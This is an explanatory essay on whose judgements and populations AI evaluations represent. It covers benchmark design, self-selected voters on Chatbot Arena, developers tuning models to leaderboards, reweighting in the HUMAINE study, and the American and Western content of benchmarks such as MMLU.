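# Whose values and populations AI evaluations represent

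## What does it mean for an AI evaluation to represent people or values?

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out how an AI system behaves and how well it performs. Companies use evaluations to compare and advertise models, researchers use them to measure progress, and governments use them to look for dangers. Each evaluation draws on somebody's judgement of what a good answer is and covers some languages, places and uses better than others. Asking whom an evaluation represents means asking whose judgements went into it and which people its results hold for.

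### The parts of an evaluation

The most common kind of evaluation is a benchmark, which consists of a set of test items and a metric. The metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. A benchmark for school arithmetic might contain a thousand word problems and use the share solved correctly as its metric. Nobody can test a system on every input it will receive, so, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, a benchmark has to use a sample of examples to represent the rest.

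Most benchmarks also need an answer key, the list of responses that count as correct. The answers to arithmetic problems are undisputed, but the key for a question like "is this joke offensive?" records an opinion, perhaps the majority view of five paid annotators.

A preference leaderboard has no answer key. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a request, sees two anonymized responses and votes for the better one. The site ranks models from many such votes. Other evaluations use a model grader, an AI model that scores another model's outputs against written criteria. The grader might be given a chatbot's reply to someone with chest pain and told to award a point if the reply urges the person to call an ambulance. Automatic grading, often by a language model, is increasingly central to how organizations compare AI systems, according to the International Network for Advanced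 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, divides evaluation into three stages: setting objectives and picking benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Values can enter at each stage, as a hypothetical test of a chatbot that gives health advice shows.

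| Choice | Example in a test of health advice |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Correct diagnosis, or whether patients understand the reply |
| Who writes the items | Doctors in one country write up the illnesses they see most |
| Answer key | One country's treatment guideline counts as right where guidelines differ |
| Raters or voters | Nurses, patients and paid crowdworkers may like different replies |
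| Grader instructions | A warning to see a doctor earns a point, or loses one for being unhelpful |
| Averaging | Rare diseases count as much as colds, or only as often as they occur |
| Pass mark | Two dangerous replies in a thousand are acceptable, or none |

Medical knowledge helps with most of these choices, but it can't settle the pass mark, which depends on what the good replies are worth and who suffers from the bad ones. Such a choice is value-laden, meaning that it rests on a judgement about what is good, fair or important as well as on facts. A team can make a choice without discussing it. For example, a team that never talks about averaging still builds some weighting into the average it publishes.

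### Samples, populations and volunteers

An evaluation's target population is the people its makers want to draw conclusions about, or on behalf of. Since evaluators can rarely ask everyone, they take a sample. In a simple random sample, researchers draw participants at random from the whole population, and everyone has the same probability of selection. In a stratified sample, they first divide the population into groups, such as regions, and then draw at random within each group.

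Open online votes, by contrast, include whoever chooses to take part. This self-selection distorts the result whenever people's reasons for taking part are correlated with the opinions being measured. If programmers visit a voting site more than pensioners do, and programmers prefer terse answers, terse models will rank higher. Adding more voters of the same kind does not correct this bias. The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, ran an enormous straw poll before the 1936 presidential election and predicted the wrong winner. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, recount how the pollster George Gallup used that failure to promote his own polls. Gallup blamed the magazine for focusing on the size of its sample rather than its composition.

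Researchers can partly correct an unrepresentative sample by post-stratification, which means reweighting the groups in the sample so that their shares match those in the target population. If women make up 20% of the voters and 50% of the population, each woman's vote counts 2.5 times and each man's 0.625 times. This works only for traits that the researchers have recorded, and only if the women who voted resemble the women who didn't. If very few women voted, a large weight counts the same few opinions more heavily without adding information about other women's views.

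Representing a population also requires choosing which traits should match. Anders Kiaer, the Norwegian statistician who proposed representative sampling to his colleagues in 1895, hoped for a miniature of the whole population. Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match on every variable and every combination of variables at once. Somebody has to decide, for example, that age and region matter and religion doesn't. They conclude that the word "representative" usually needs qualifying, and it is a good habit to ask in which respects an evaluation described that way is representative, and of which population.

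### Being like people and acting for them

Gallup called his polls a way to restore the voice of the common man and described his samples as miniature electorates. This conflates two meanings of "representation". A sample represents a population statistically when it matches that population in stated respects, whereas political representation means that someone acts for you and answers to you.

The standard account of political representation comes from the theorist Hanna Pitkin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she distinguished four views. The formal view concerns how representatives get their position and how constituents can punish or remove them. The descriptive view concerns whether representatives resemble the people they represent, the symbolic view whether those people accept them as representatives, and the substantive view whether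 they advance those people's interests. A survey sample is representative in the descriptive sense at best, and its members have no mandate and can't be voted out.

Resemblance and agency can conflict, as Chasalow and Levy show with an example from American farming. In 1862 a farm magazine, worried that speculators were spreading false news about harvests, asked readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on local crops. The US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These volunteers were deliberately unlike their neighbours, since they were chosen for being better judges of crops. By the 1920s the reports had proved inaccurate, so the department asked farmers to report only on their own farms and eventually turned to probability sampling. The change ended lasting relationships with a network of reporters, and the figures came to serve government planning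 more than they served farmers.

In AI also, describing people's preferences accurately is different from giving them influence. Suppose a company had a perfect random sample of Kenyans rank its chatbots. The ranking would describe Kenyan preferences accurately, but the company could still ignore it. Conversely, a consumer advocate on the company's safety board might have influence on Kenyans' behalf without resembling the average Kenyan in any way.

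### Representative of what, of whom, and for which purpose

Matching the population can be the wrong aim on purely technical grounds too. This is the main argument of *Representation in AI Evaluations*, by Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), most of them researchers at Google DeepMind. They compare a test set to a compressed photograph of deep space, where the details to keep depend on what the picture is for. Blurring the dark between the galaxies reduces the file size and suits an astronomer who studies galaxies, but it ruins the picture for one who studies the dark.

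Their framework consists of three questions: what should the evaluation represent, which groups should it represent, and what kind of representation does its purpose require? For example, a system that reads street signs might be going on sale in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom. The "what" is the range of signs and their meanings, and the groups are the four countries. The purpose is to catch failures before release, so the test set should contain every type of sign from every country, ideally in urban and rural settings, new and worn, and in varied light. The system could do very well on a test set of only American signs without its maker learning how well it reads British ones.

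In a second, harder example, Bergman and colleagues imagine a developer building a filter for hate speech in Portuguese that should work wherever people speak the language, including Brazil, Portugal, Angola and Mozambique. The easy way to build the test is to take a random sample of Portuguese posts from the web. Brazilian posts would dominate the sample because Brazil has by far the most speakers, and people wealthy enough to be online would be overrepresented. But abusive language differs from place to place. The word "bicha" means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil, so a filter tuned to one country will make mistakes in the other. The researchers then suppose that experts report ten times as many distinct hateful words and phrases in the Portuguese of Portugal as in the Brazilian variety. Covering the two vocabularies equally would then take about ten times as many test items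 from Portugal, the far smaller country.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Brazil has roughly twenty times Portugal's population. Suppose a filter catches 95% of hate speech from Brazil but only 50% from Portugal, and the developer can use 1,100 test items, all of them hateful.

| How the developer divides the items | From Brazil | From Portugal | Overall share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
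| In proportion to population | 1,048 | 52 | 93% |
| Equally | 550 | 550 | 73% |
| By variety of hateful language | 100 | 1,000 | 54% |

The filter is the same in every row. With the proportional test, the developer sees 93% and ships a product that fails half the time in Portugal. A developer who looked at Portugal separately would have only 52 items, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

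But the 54% in the bottom row is also misleading, because it's far below what a typical Portuguese speaker would experience. A proportional sample is the right choice for estimating a population average. Bergman and colleagues accept random sampling for that purpose, as in political polling, but object to using it to find failures. It makes sense to build the test for coverage, then either report each country's result separately or reweight the results before quoting a single figure.

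They recommend what they call "subject-domain representation", which means choosing the groups deliberately and then sampling the full variety of cases the system will handle within each one. The relevant groups are primarily the people whose words, faces or bodies the system processes, who are often not its users. For example, a radiologist uses software that screens X-rays, but patients bear the consequences if it works badly on people like them. Test-makers seldom did this. In a review of 32 papers from the 2022 datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Bergman and colleagues found that about a third built on existing datasets and nearly another third gathered data from the web. A quarter claimed diversity and an eighth claimed representation. Three of the 32 explicitly considered groups of people when putting their data together.

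The framework has limits, some of which Bergman and colleagues acknowledge. Test sets become outdated as slang changes and countries replace their signs. Some communities would rather stay out of a dataset than accept the surveillance that inclusion may bring. The most serious limit is that the method needs a defined use. Bergman and colleagues think a properly representative evaluation is probably infeasible for general-purpose models, including the chatbots that most people now mean by AI, because anyone may use them for anything. Evaluators can still state which groups and uses a test covers and claim nothing about the others.

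### What "democratic" can mean

Makers of evaluations, and of AI generally, often describe their work as democratic or as "democratizing" something. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined what researchers mean by this in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*. They searched four major publication venues in machine learning and language technology, up to November 2023, for words containing "democra". After removing irrelevant uses, such as the names of political parties, they had 916 passages from 506 papers. Of these papers, 213 discussed democratization, and they overwhelmingly used it to mean cheaper or easier access to technology. About 59% of the 213 didn't state what would bring it about, and 75% gave no goal for it. Papers that mentioned democracy in other contexts were more likely to link it to deliberation, debate and collective decisions. Subramonian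 and colleagues recommend that writers use the word "access" when that is what they mean.

They acknowledge that their keyword search misses papers that discuss public control in other words, and that their survey stops in 2023. The survey also covers AI research in general, not evaluations in particular. Still, the usage persists in work on evaluation. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) does define the term, as accessibility, open participation, knowledge sharing and affordability. Apart from a mention of transparent governance for shared code, this definition is also about access.

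Open access is one of at least five things that "represent" can mean for an AI evaluation. Anyone may download the test, run it or contribute to it. This is useful, particularly to people outside rich laboratories, but it does not determine who decides what the test contains.

Representation can also mean that every vote counts equally. Subramonian and colleagues quote a paper that calls its method "totally democratic" for this reason. But votes can count equally even when the voters are a very unusual group, and on a site that allows repeat visits, a person who votes every day has more say than one who votes once.

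A representative sample addresses the problem of atypical voters. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) argue that a process whose participants select themselves has only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. They favour sortition, in which organizers draw participants by a stratified lottery, as many citizens' assemblies do.

Deliberation gives people a chance to learn, argue and change their minds before deciding. Preference leaderboards leave it out, which is one of sarin and Bao's criticisms in *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations* (2024). They argue that no formula for adding up votes can produce alignment with people's values if those people never had a chance to talk to one another. But they acknowledge that discussion takes time, and that when a company profits from the result, more discussion means more unpaid work.

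The most demanding sense of representation is control over the outcome. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) grades this control on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 a company or other authority decides alone, and at level 1 a public process informs the authority's decision. At level 2 the public process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under rules fixed in advance. At level 3 the public process's decision is binding. At level 4 binding processes start automatically under agreed conditions, and at level 5 the public process also governs when and how such processes happen. For example, a citizens' panel that advises a company on the pass mark for a safety test would be at level 1, and a panel whose choice of pass mark was binding would be at level 3.

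These meanings can conflict. Seger and colleagues note that a public with real control over AI might vote to restrict access to it. A panel in charge of a benchmark could likewise decide to keep the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. A high rating in one sense also doesn't imply a high rating in another. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 for its binding rulings on individual posts, though the board wasn't designed to be representative of the public. They place Meta's Community Forums on AI, which do aim for a representative group of participants, at level 1.

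## Who votes in preference leaderboards, and would other voters change the ranking?

Chatbot Arena lets anyone vote and counts every vote equally, so its voters are self-selected rather than sampled. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now run by a company called Arena. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena makes its money by selling evaluations, partly to the developers whose models it ranks. These sales were bringing in money at an annual rate of $100 million in June, according to Constantin (2026), *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

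### How votes become ratings

Visitors can ask about anything. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), they see two anonymous answers and can continue the conversation until they have a preference. They then click one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. Votes cast after that don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and one person may vote as often as they like.

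Simply counting wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would win more often. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their contests. It gives each competitor a rating. If models A and B have ratings a and b, then

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and the higher-rated model's chance rises as the gap in ratings widens. A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models that were never compared directly can still get comparable ratings if a chain of shared opponents connects them. Arena weights the votes so that the pairs it shows most often don't dominate. It also adjusts for style, so that a model gains less from features such as longer answers.

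On the published scale, which comes from chess, a 400-point gap means the higher-rated model is favored ten to one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the overall ranking with 1,507 points, give or take 5, and every model in the top ten had more than 1,492. The formula gives a model with 1,507 points a 52% chance of beating one with 1,492, so their order would reverse if three voters in a hundred switched sides.

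The rating formula includes a term for each model but none for the voter, so it treats all votes as if they came from one population with one set of tastes. A rating therefore describes how well a model does with the people who happened to vote.

### Who votes, and what they ask

Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers". The public voting records include the language of each request but not the voter's age, country or occupation, so outsiders can't check this expectation closely or reweight the votes to match a population.

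The voting records show that people take part unevenly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed the records up to August 2024 and found 491,867 voter identifiers, of which the most active 1% cast 22% of the votes. Each identifier is scrambled and derived from a network address, so an office may count as one voter and a person with two connections as two.

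Arena tells visitors in its FAQ that the leaderboard becomes more "representative" the more they vote. More votes make the ratings more precise, but as with the *Literary Digest* poll, they don't correct for the people missing from the sample.

The requests are varied, but they may not match what the public would ask. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, including poetry, programming and medical questions, and the largest made up only about 1% of the total. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, describes its users as leaning towards software developers. It cites a set of 33,000 Arena requests in which nobody mentioned Chaucer and dozens of people asked about *Star Trek*. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by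 December 2024.

Voters don't click at random. Chiang and colleagues had experts judge a sample of the same contests, checking facts with a search engine. Ordinary voters agreed with an expert 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90%. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, so the result is better evidence that voters are careful than that their tastes are typical.

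Chen and colleagues found some evidence that the ranking of models can stay the same even when voters' standards change a lot. They followed pairs of models that had not changed, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Yet among people who picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share stayed flat. The comparison covers only earlier and later visitors to one site, though, and people who never visit could still disagree with both groups.

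Rankings vary more when voters are split by language. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) used about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages to compute a separate ranking for each language family. For each of the five leading models, the rank within a language family differed from the overall rank by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4, one of the five, came last among the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Some of this variation is probably noise. Fifty-two models form 1,326 pairs, so even the full dataset has only about 67 votes per pair, and a small language family has far fewer. A model may also write worse Arabic than English, in which case its lower rank reflects its abilities rather than Arabic speakers' tastes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which proposes a different way of counting votes, also found substantial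 disagreement between groups of Arena voters over which model in a pair was better.

A different host can attract different voters. The French government runs an arena for a mainly French-speaking general audience, and it had collected 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (2026). Its voters are still volunteers, and they can influence which models are compared. In the data behind *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), users had picked both models in 19% of the contests with a winner.

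### Tuning a model to the voters

Who votes matters more if developers adapt their models to voters' preferences. Singh and colleagues investigated whether developers do this, using records of 2 million contests and an audit of 243 models. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, a developer that enters its own models on Arena.

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and see the scores before deciding what to release. In their best-known finding, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. They found none from academic laboratories. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, because the highest of several noisy scores is higher on average than a single score, even when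 the variants are equally good.

To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference is ordinary statistical noise because the margins of error overlap. That is correct, since each margin was about 20 points. But a developer who can choose which score to publish will publish 1,069 and benefit from the noise.

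Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how large this advantage is. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that the best score kept rising as a developer tested more variants. One passage of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

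The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Arena's figure measures the effect of luck, which new votes correct. In the simulation, some variants appeal to voters more than others, and that advantage would persist with new votes. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it is one depends on who votes, since a developer choosing among 27 variants learns which one Arena's visitors like best, and people with other tastes may prefer a different one.

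Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was an example of such tailoring. In April 2025, Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena's data helps. They trained three copies of a model on data that was 0%, 30% and 70% Arena material, and compared each with a rival model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%, while scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell slightly. Arena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, decides the winners on ArenaHard. The experiment therefore can't show how much a developer would gain on the live site, but it does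 show that a model can get much better at answering one group's requests without getting better in general.

This matters because developers receive very unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena objected that their audit undercounted open models, which anyone can download, and put these models' share of the contests at 40.9%. But the audit's figures, 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, add up to 38.6%, only 2.3 percentage points below Arena's.

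When a leaderboard retires a model, the model keeps a rating based on the tastes and requests of past visitors. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models, while officially listing 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through, just as the mix of tasks changed, altered the order of the others. A leaderboard can therefore combine the votes of several populations without anyone having decided how much each should count.

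Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025, LMArena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* a "preliminary" label for models that had gone through anonymous testing. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released version. Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company publishes a list of retired models, and a developer that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. But developers may still test several variants and receive the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of variants, for instance to three at a time.

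### Reweighting the voters

A different set of voters can change the winner even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose model A competes with model B, and support for A falls with age.

| Age group | Votes for A | Share of volunteers | Share of population | Weight of each vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 70% | 28% | 0.4 |
| Middle-aged | 50% | 20% | 33% | 1.65 |
| Older | 40% | 10% | 39% | 3.9 |

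Among the volunteers, A gets 0.70 × 60% + 0.20 × 50% + 0.10 × 40% = 56% of the votes and wins. Post-stratification replaces the volunteers' age shares with those of the population. A then gets 0.28 × 60% + 0.33 × 50% + 0.39 × 40%, or about 49%, so B wins. On Arena's scale, A goes from about 42 points ahead to about 8 points behind.

Between two models, reweighting can reverse the result only if the groups disagree about the winner. A model's overall vote share is a weighted average of its shares in each group, so it always lies between the highest and the lowest. If A had won 60%, 58% and 55% of the votes in the three groups, no set of weights could have made B win.

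Reweighting also makes the result less precise. With 1,000 volunteers, only 100 would be older people, yet they would account for 39% of the weighted result. The margin of error would grow from about 3 to 4.5 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish 49% from a tie. With this mix of ages, it would take roughly 17,000 votes to be confident that B was ahead. Recruiting more older people from the start is usually cheaper.

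### HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) combined targeted recruitment with reweighting. The project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, which supplies paid participants for online studies and employs all three authors. The researchers aimed for similar numbers in 22 strata: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, and the supporters of three political groupings in the US and five in the UK. One person could belong to several strata and take part once for each.

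Participants earned £9 an hour. They chose their own topic and wrote to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, with a median of six. An AI model checked for low effort, and the team removed participants who got three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of the total. After the conversation, participants chose a winner or a tie on five criteria: task performance and reasoning; communication; smoothness of interaction; trust, ethics and safety; and overall quality. This produced 119,890 judgements on 28 models.

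The researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties and for differences between groups. Each model has a baseline skill, plus an adjustment for the participant's age group, another for ethnicity and a third for politics. For a particular participant, model A's advantage over model B is

η = (A's skill − B's skill) + (sum of A's adjustments − sum of B's adjustments) / √3

The chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are then in the ratio e^η : ν : e^(−η), where ν is larger for questions on which people often choose a tie. Dividing by √3 keeps three adjustments together on the same scale as one. To estimate a model's skill for the whole population, the team averaged the model's adjustments using census shares instead of the participants' shares, as in the invented example. They then calculated each model's expected points from playing all 27 others once, with one point for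 a win and half a point for a tie.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Lower in the ranking, many models were statistically indistinguishable. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

The clearest example of an age difference is Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral. It ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the older group in both countries.

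Each stratum produced between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so an average model took part in only about 130 to 190, and models of similar quality could easily swap places by chance. But chance should affect ethnic and political groups about as much as age groups, because their samples were about the same size, so the larger shifts between age groups probably reflect a real difference.

This difference need not be one of taste, however. Participants chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have asked for different things. Changing who votes on a leaderboard therefore also changes the questions. Health and medicine was the most common topic, at 12.9% of conversations, followed by sport, technology and cooking. Only 2.4% of conversations were requests for technical help, so the participants don't appear to have been mostly programmers.

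HUMAINE can't show directly how Arena's ranking would change with representative voters, because the two projects differ in much more than their participants. For example, Arena doesn't require three turns of conversation. Still, versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro also held three of the top five places in the Arena data that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* used. This overlap suggests that a model with a clear lead would probably keep it under many different sets of voters. The order could change in close contests, such as those in Arena's top ten in September 2026.

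People chose a tie in 10% of comparisons when naming an overall winner but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest either that the models were about equally safe or that ordinary conversations give people too little to judge by. If someone asks for a pasta recipe, both models will probably seem safe. When naming an overall winner, older people chose ties more often than the youngest group did (12.5% against 9.7%).

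The study covers only two countries, and its participants had signed up for paid online research. A 70-year-old who does this may be more comfortable with computers than most people of that age, and weighting by age can't correct for that difference. Petrova and colleagues didn't stratify by gender, education or income. Neither country's census records party support, so the political weights must depend on another source.

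The statistical model also assumes that age, ethnicity and politics each have a separate effect, so that age changes preferences by the same amount whatever a person's politics. Suppose older Republicans liked an AI model much more than younger Republicans did, while older Democrats liked it much less than younger Democrats did. A single adjustment for age would average the two patterns and might show no effect. With this assumption, the researchers only needed the population's share of each age, ethnic and political group, not the share of every combination.

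Prolific also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells access to participants and gains if AI developers conclude that volunteers aren't good enough. But the team published its data, so others can check the analysis. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* uses a later version of the data, with 174,000 votes on 33 models.

### Residents, users or the people affected

Better recruitment and weighting help only once someone has decided which population the votes should represent. HUMAINE aims to represent the residents of two countries. That would suit a government choosing a chatbot for a public service, because the chatbot has to work for people who have never used one.

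A company that wants to satisfy its customers has reason to weight votes to match its users rather than residents. If 50% of users in the invented example are young, 30% middle-aged and 20% older, Model A gets 53% of the vote. A is then the better choice for the average user, while B remains the better choice for the average resident. The company must also decide whether to count people or conversations. Its heaviest users should count more, as they do on Arena, if it wants most conversations to go well, but not if it wants most customers to be satisfied.

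Choosing users as voters is a problem because who uses chatbots depends on the existing products. People who dislike today's chatbots stop using them, and the remaining users then vote for similar ones. Petrova and colleagues warn about this kind of loop, in which developers tune models to the feedback of technically minded people and gradually exclude everyone else. Including non-users would counteract it, although someone who has spent fifteen minutes with a chatbot may not know what they would value after a year.

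Neither group includes everyone whom a model affects, such as the patients in the earlier example of software that screens X-rays. A landlord might, for example, ask two chatbots for a letter refusing to return a tenant's deposit. The landlord would probably vote for the more intimidating letter, even if it misstated the law, so the vote would record only how well the letter served the landlord. Reweighting landlords' votes by age or politics wouldn't help, because no tenant took part in the conversation. An evaluator who cared about tenants could recruit some, show them both letters and ask which one left them better informed about their rights. A separate question is whether voting gives any of these people power over AI, which critics of crowdsourced leaderboards doubt.

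## How far beyond the people and places it was built from does a benchmark score apply?

Even when a benchmark is scored with an answer key instead of people's votes, its makers' choice of questions and answers limits the score's scope of applicability, meaning the populations, languages and uses for which it supports a conclusion. A high score on an American bar exam is good evidence that a model can answer American legal questions, but very little evidence that it can help with a tenancy dispute in Jakarta.

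Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. A test can have it in one place but not in another. For example, an arithmetic problem about batting averages also tests knowledge of baseball, which people in Oslo are less likely to have than people in Ohio.

### From a concept to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from political science that divides measurement into four levels. Their main example is measuring how much demeaning text a chatbot produces.

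The first level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by "demeaning" when applied to any group. The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition that picks out some of those meanings. An evaluator might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a list of patterns to look for, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The third level is the measurement instrument, here the annotators, their written guidelines and a rule for adding up what they find. The fourth is the measurements, the numbers the instrument produces.

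Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. Two well-known tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only a broad definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped make them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization counts as one, and they may have disagreed with one another. Writing out the second level, the detailed definition, also lets more people contribute. Someone with a disability may have no opinion about the scoring code but can point out that the definition's list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a standard format for such definitions and a worksheet for checking them.

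On this account, a test is valid or invalid for a particular use. Wallach and colleagues say evaluators have to check validity again whenever they use a test in a new context. A test of the Portuguese hate-speech filter, for example, would need a separate check for each country.

### How often benchmarks meet this standard

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how language-model benchmarks handle these steps. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and an AI model screened out the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

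About 78% of the 445 benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. About 53% offered evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to. The reviewers set a low bar for this evidence, since an argument that the design better captured users' intentions could count. Only 16% used error margins or statistical tests to compare models.

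Benchmark developers often chose items for convenience. Around 12% of the benchmarks used only items from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27% used some. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that many AI developers use as a test. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems contain numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on them doesn't predict how well it would handle larger numbers.

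The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and its reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper. It also covers only what benchmark makers wrote about validity, not whether their tests work.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked at the second question by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two tests of the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, and tests of different things should agree less. But safety tests of the same concept often agreed only weakly, and tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed about as much as tests of the same ability did.

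BBQ is a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. Desai and colleagues found that this score ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did. A customer who takes the score as a sign of fairness may be looking mostly at reasoning ability. However, weak agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is bad, because they can use different but reasonable definitions of the same word.

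### How a general test can be local

MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, is a general knowledge exam of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, drawn from English-language sources. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) took 50 questions from each subject and had at least three people mark whether answering each one correctly required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect.

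By majority vote, 792 of the 2,850 MMLU questions (28%) required knowledge of a particular culture or region. That figure covers every culture and region, although the paper says at one point that all 792 require knowledge of Western cultures. Among the questions with a single culture tag, 86.5% were Western, and about three quarters of the Western questions that could be tied to one country concerned the United States. Among those with a single region tag, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Overall, roughly one in eight MMLU questions needs knowledge of North America.

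The proportion of culturally sensitive questions was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science, technology and mathematics. Every sampled question in "Moral Scenarios" was culturally sensitive, because the instructions specify US moral standards. A model that answered by another country's standards could lose points. Political tests built around disputes between American parties have the same limit.

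Singh, Romanou and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each of 42 languages, using all the annotated questions, only the culturally sensitive ones, and only the neutral ones. Compared with the ranking on all the questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the neutral ones. The models were from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores themselves are out of date.

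This comparison exaggerates the effect of culture. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so the two rankings were bound to be similar. The subjects also differ, with 56% of the sensitive questions coming from the humanities, against 10% of the neutral ones. A model that is good at history would rank higher on the sensitive questions even if culture made no difference. Most changes in rank were also small, typically a single place.

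In a later study, *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues found much more stable rankings. Sensitive and neutral questions from translated MMLU put their 29 models in almost the same order. The models ranged from tiny to very large, which makes similar rankings more likely because the large ones do better on nearly everything. Still, MMLU's American content seems to affect what a score means more than which model comes out ahead.

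MMLU isn't unusual in where its content comes from. For *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) read the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks and analysed the contents of 20. They chose the 30 based on citation counts and which tests developers of leading models reported.

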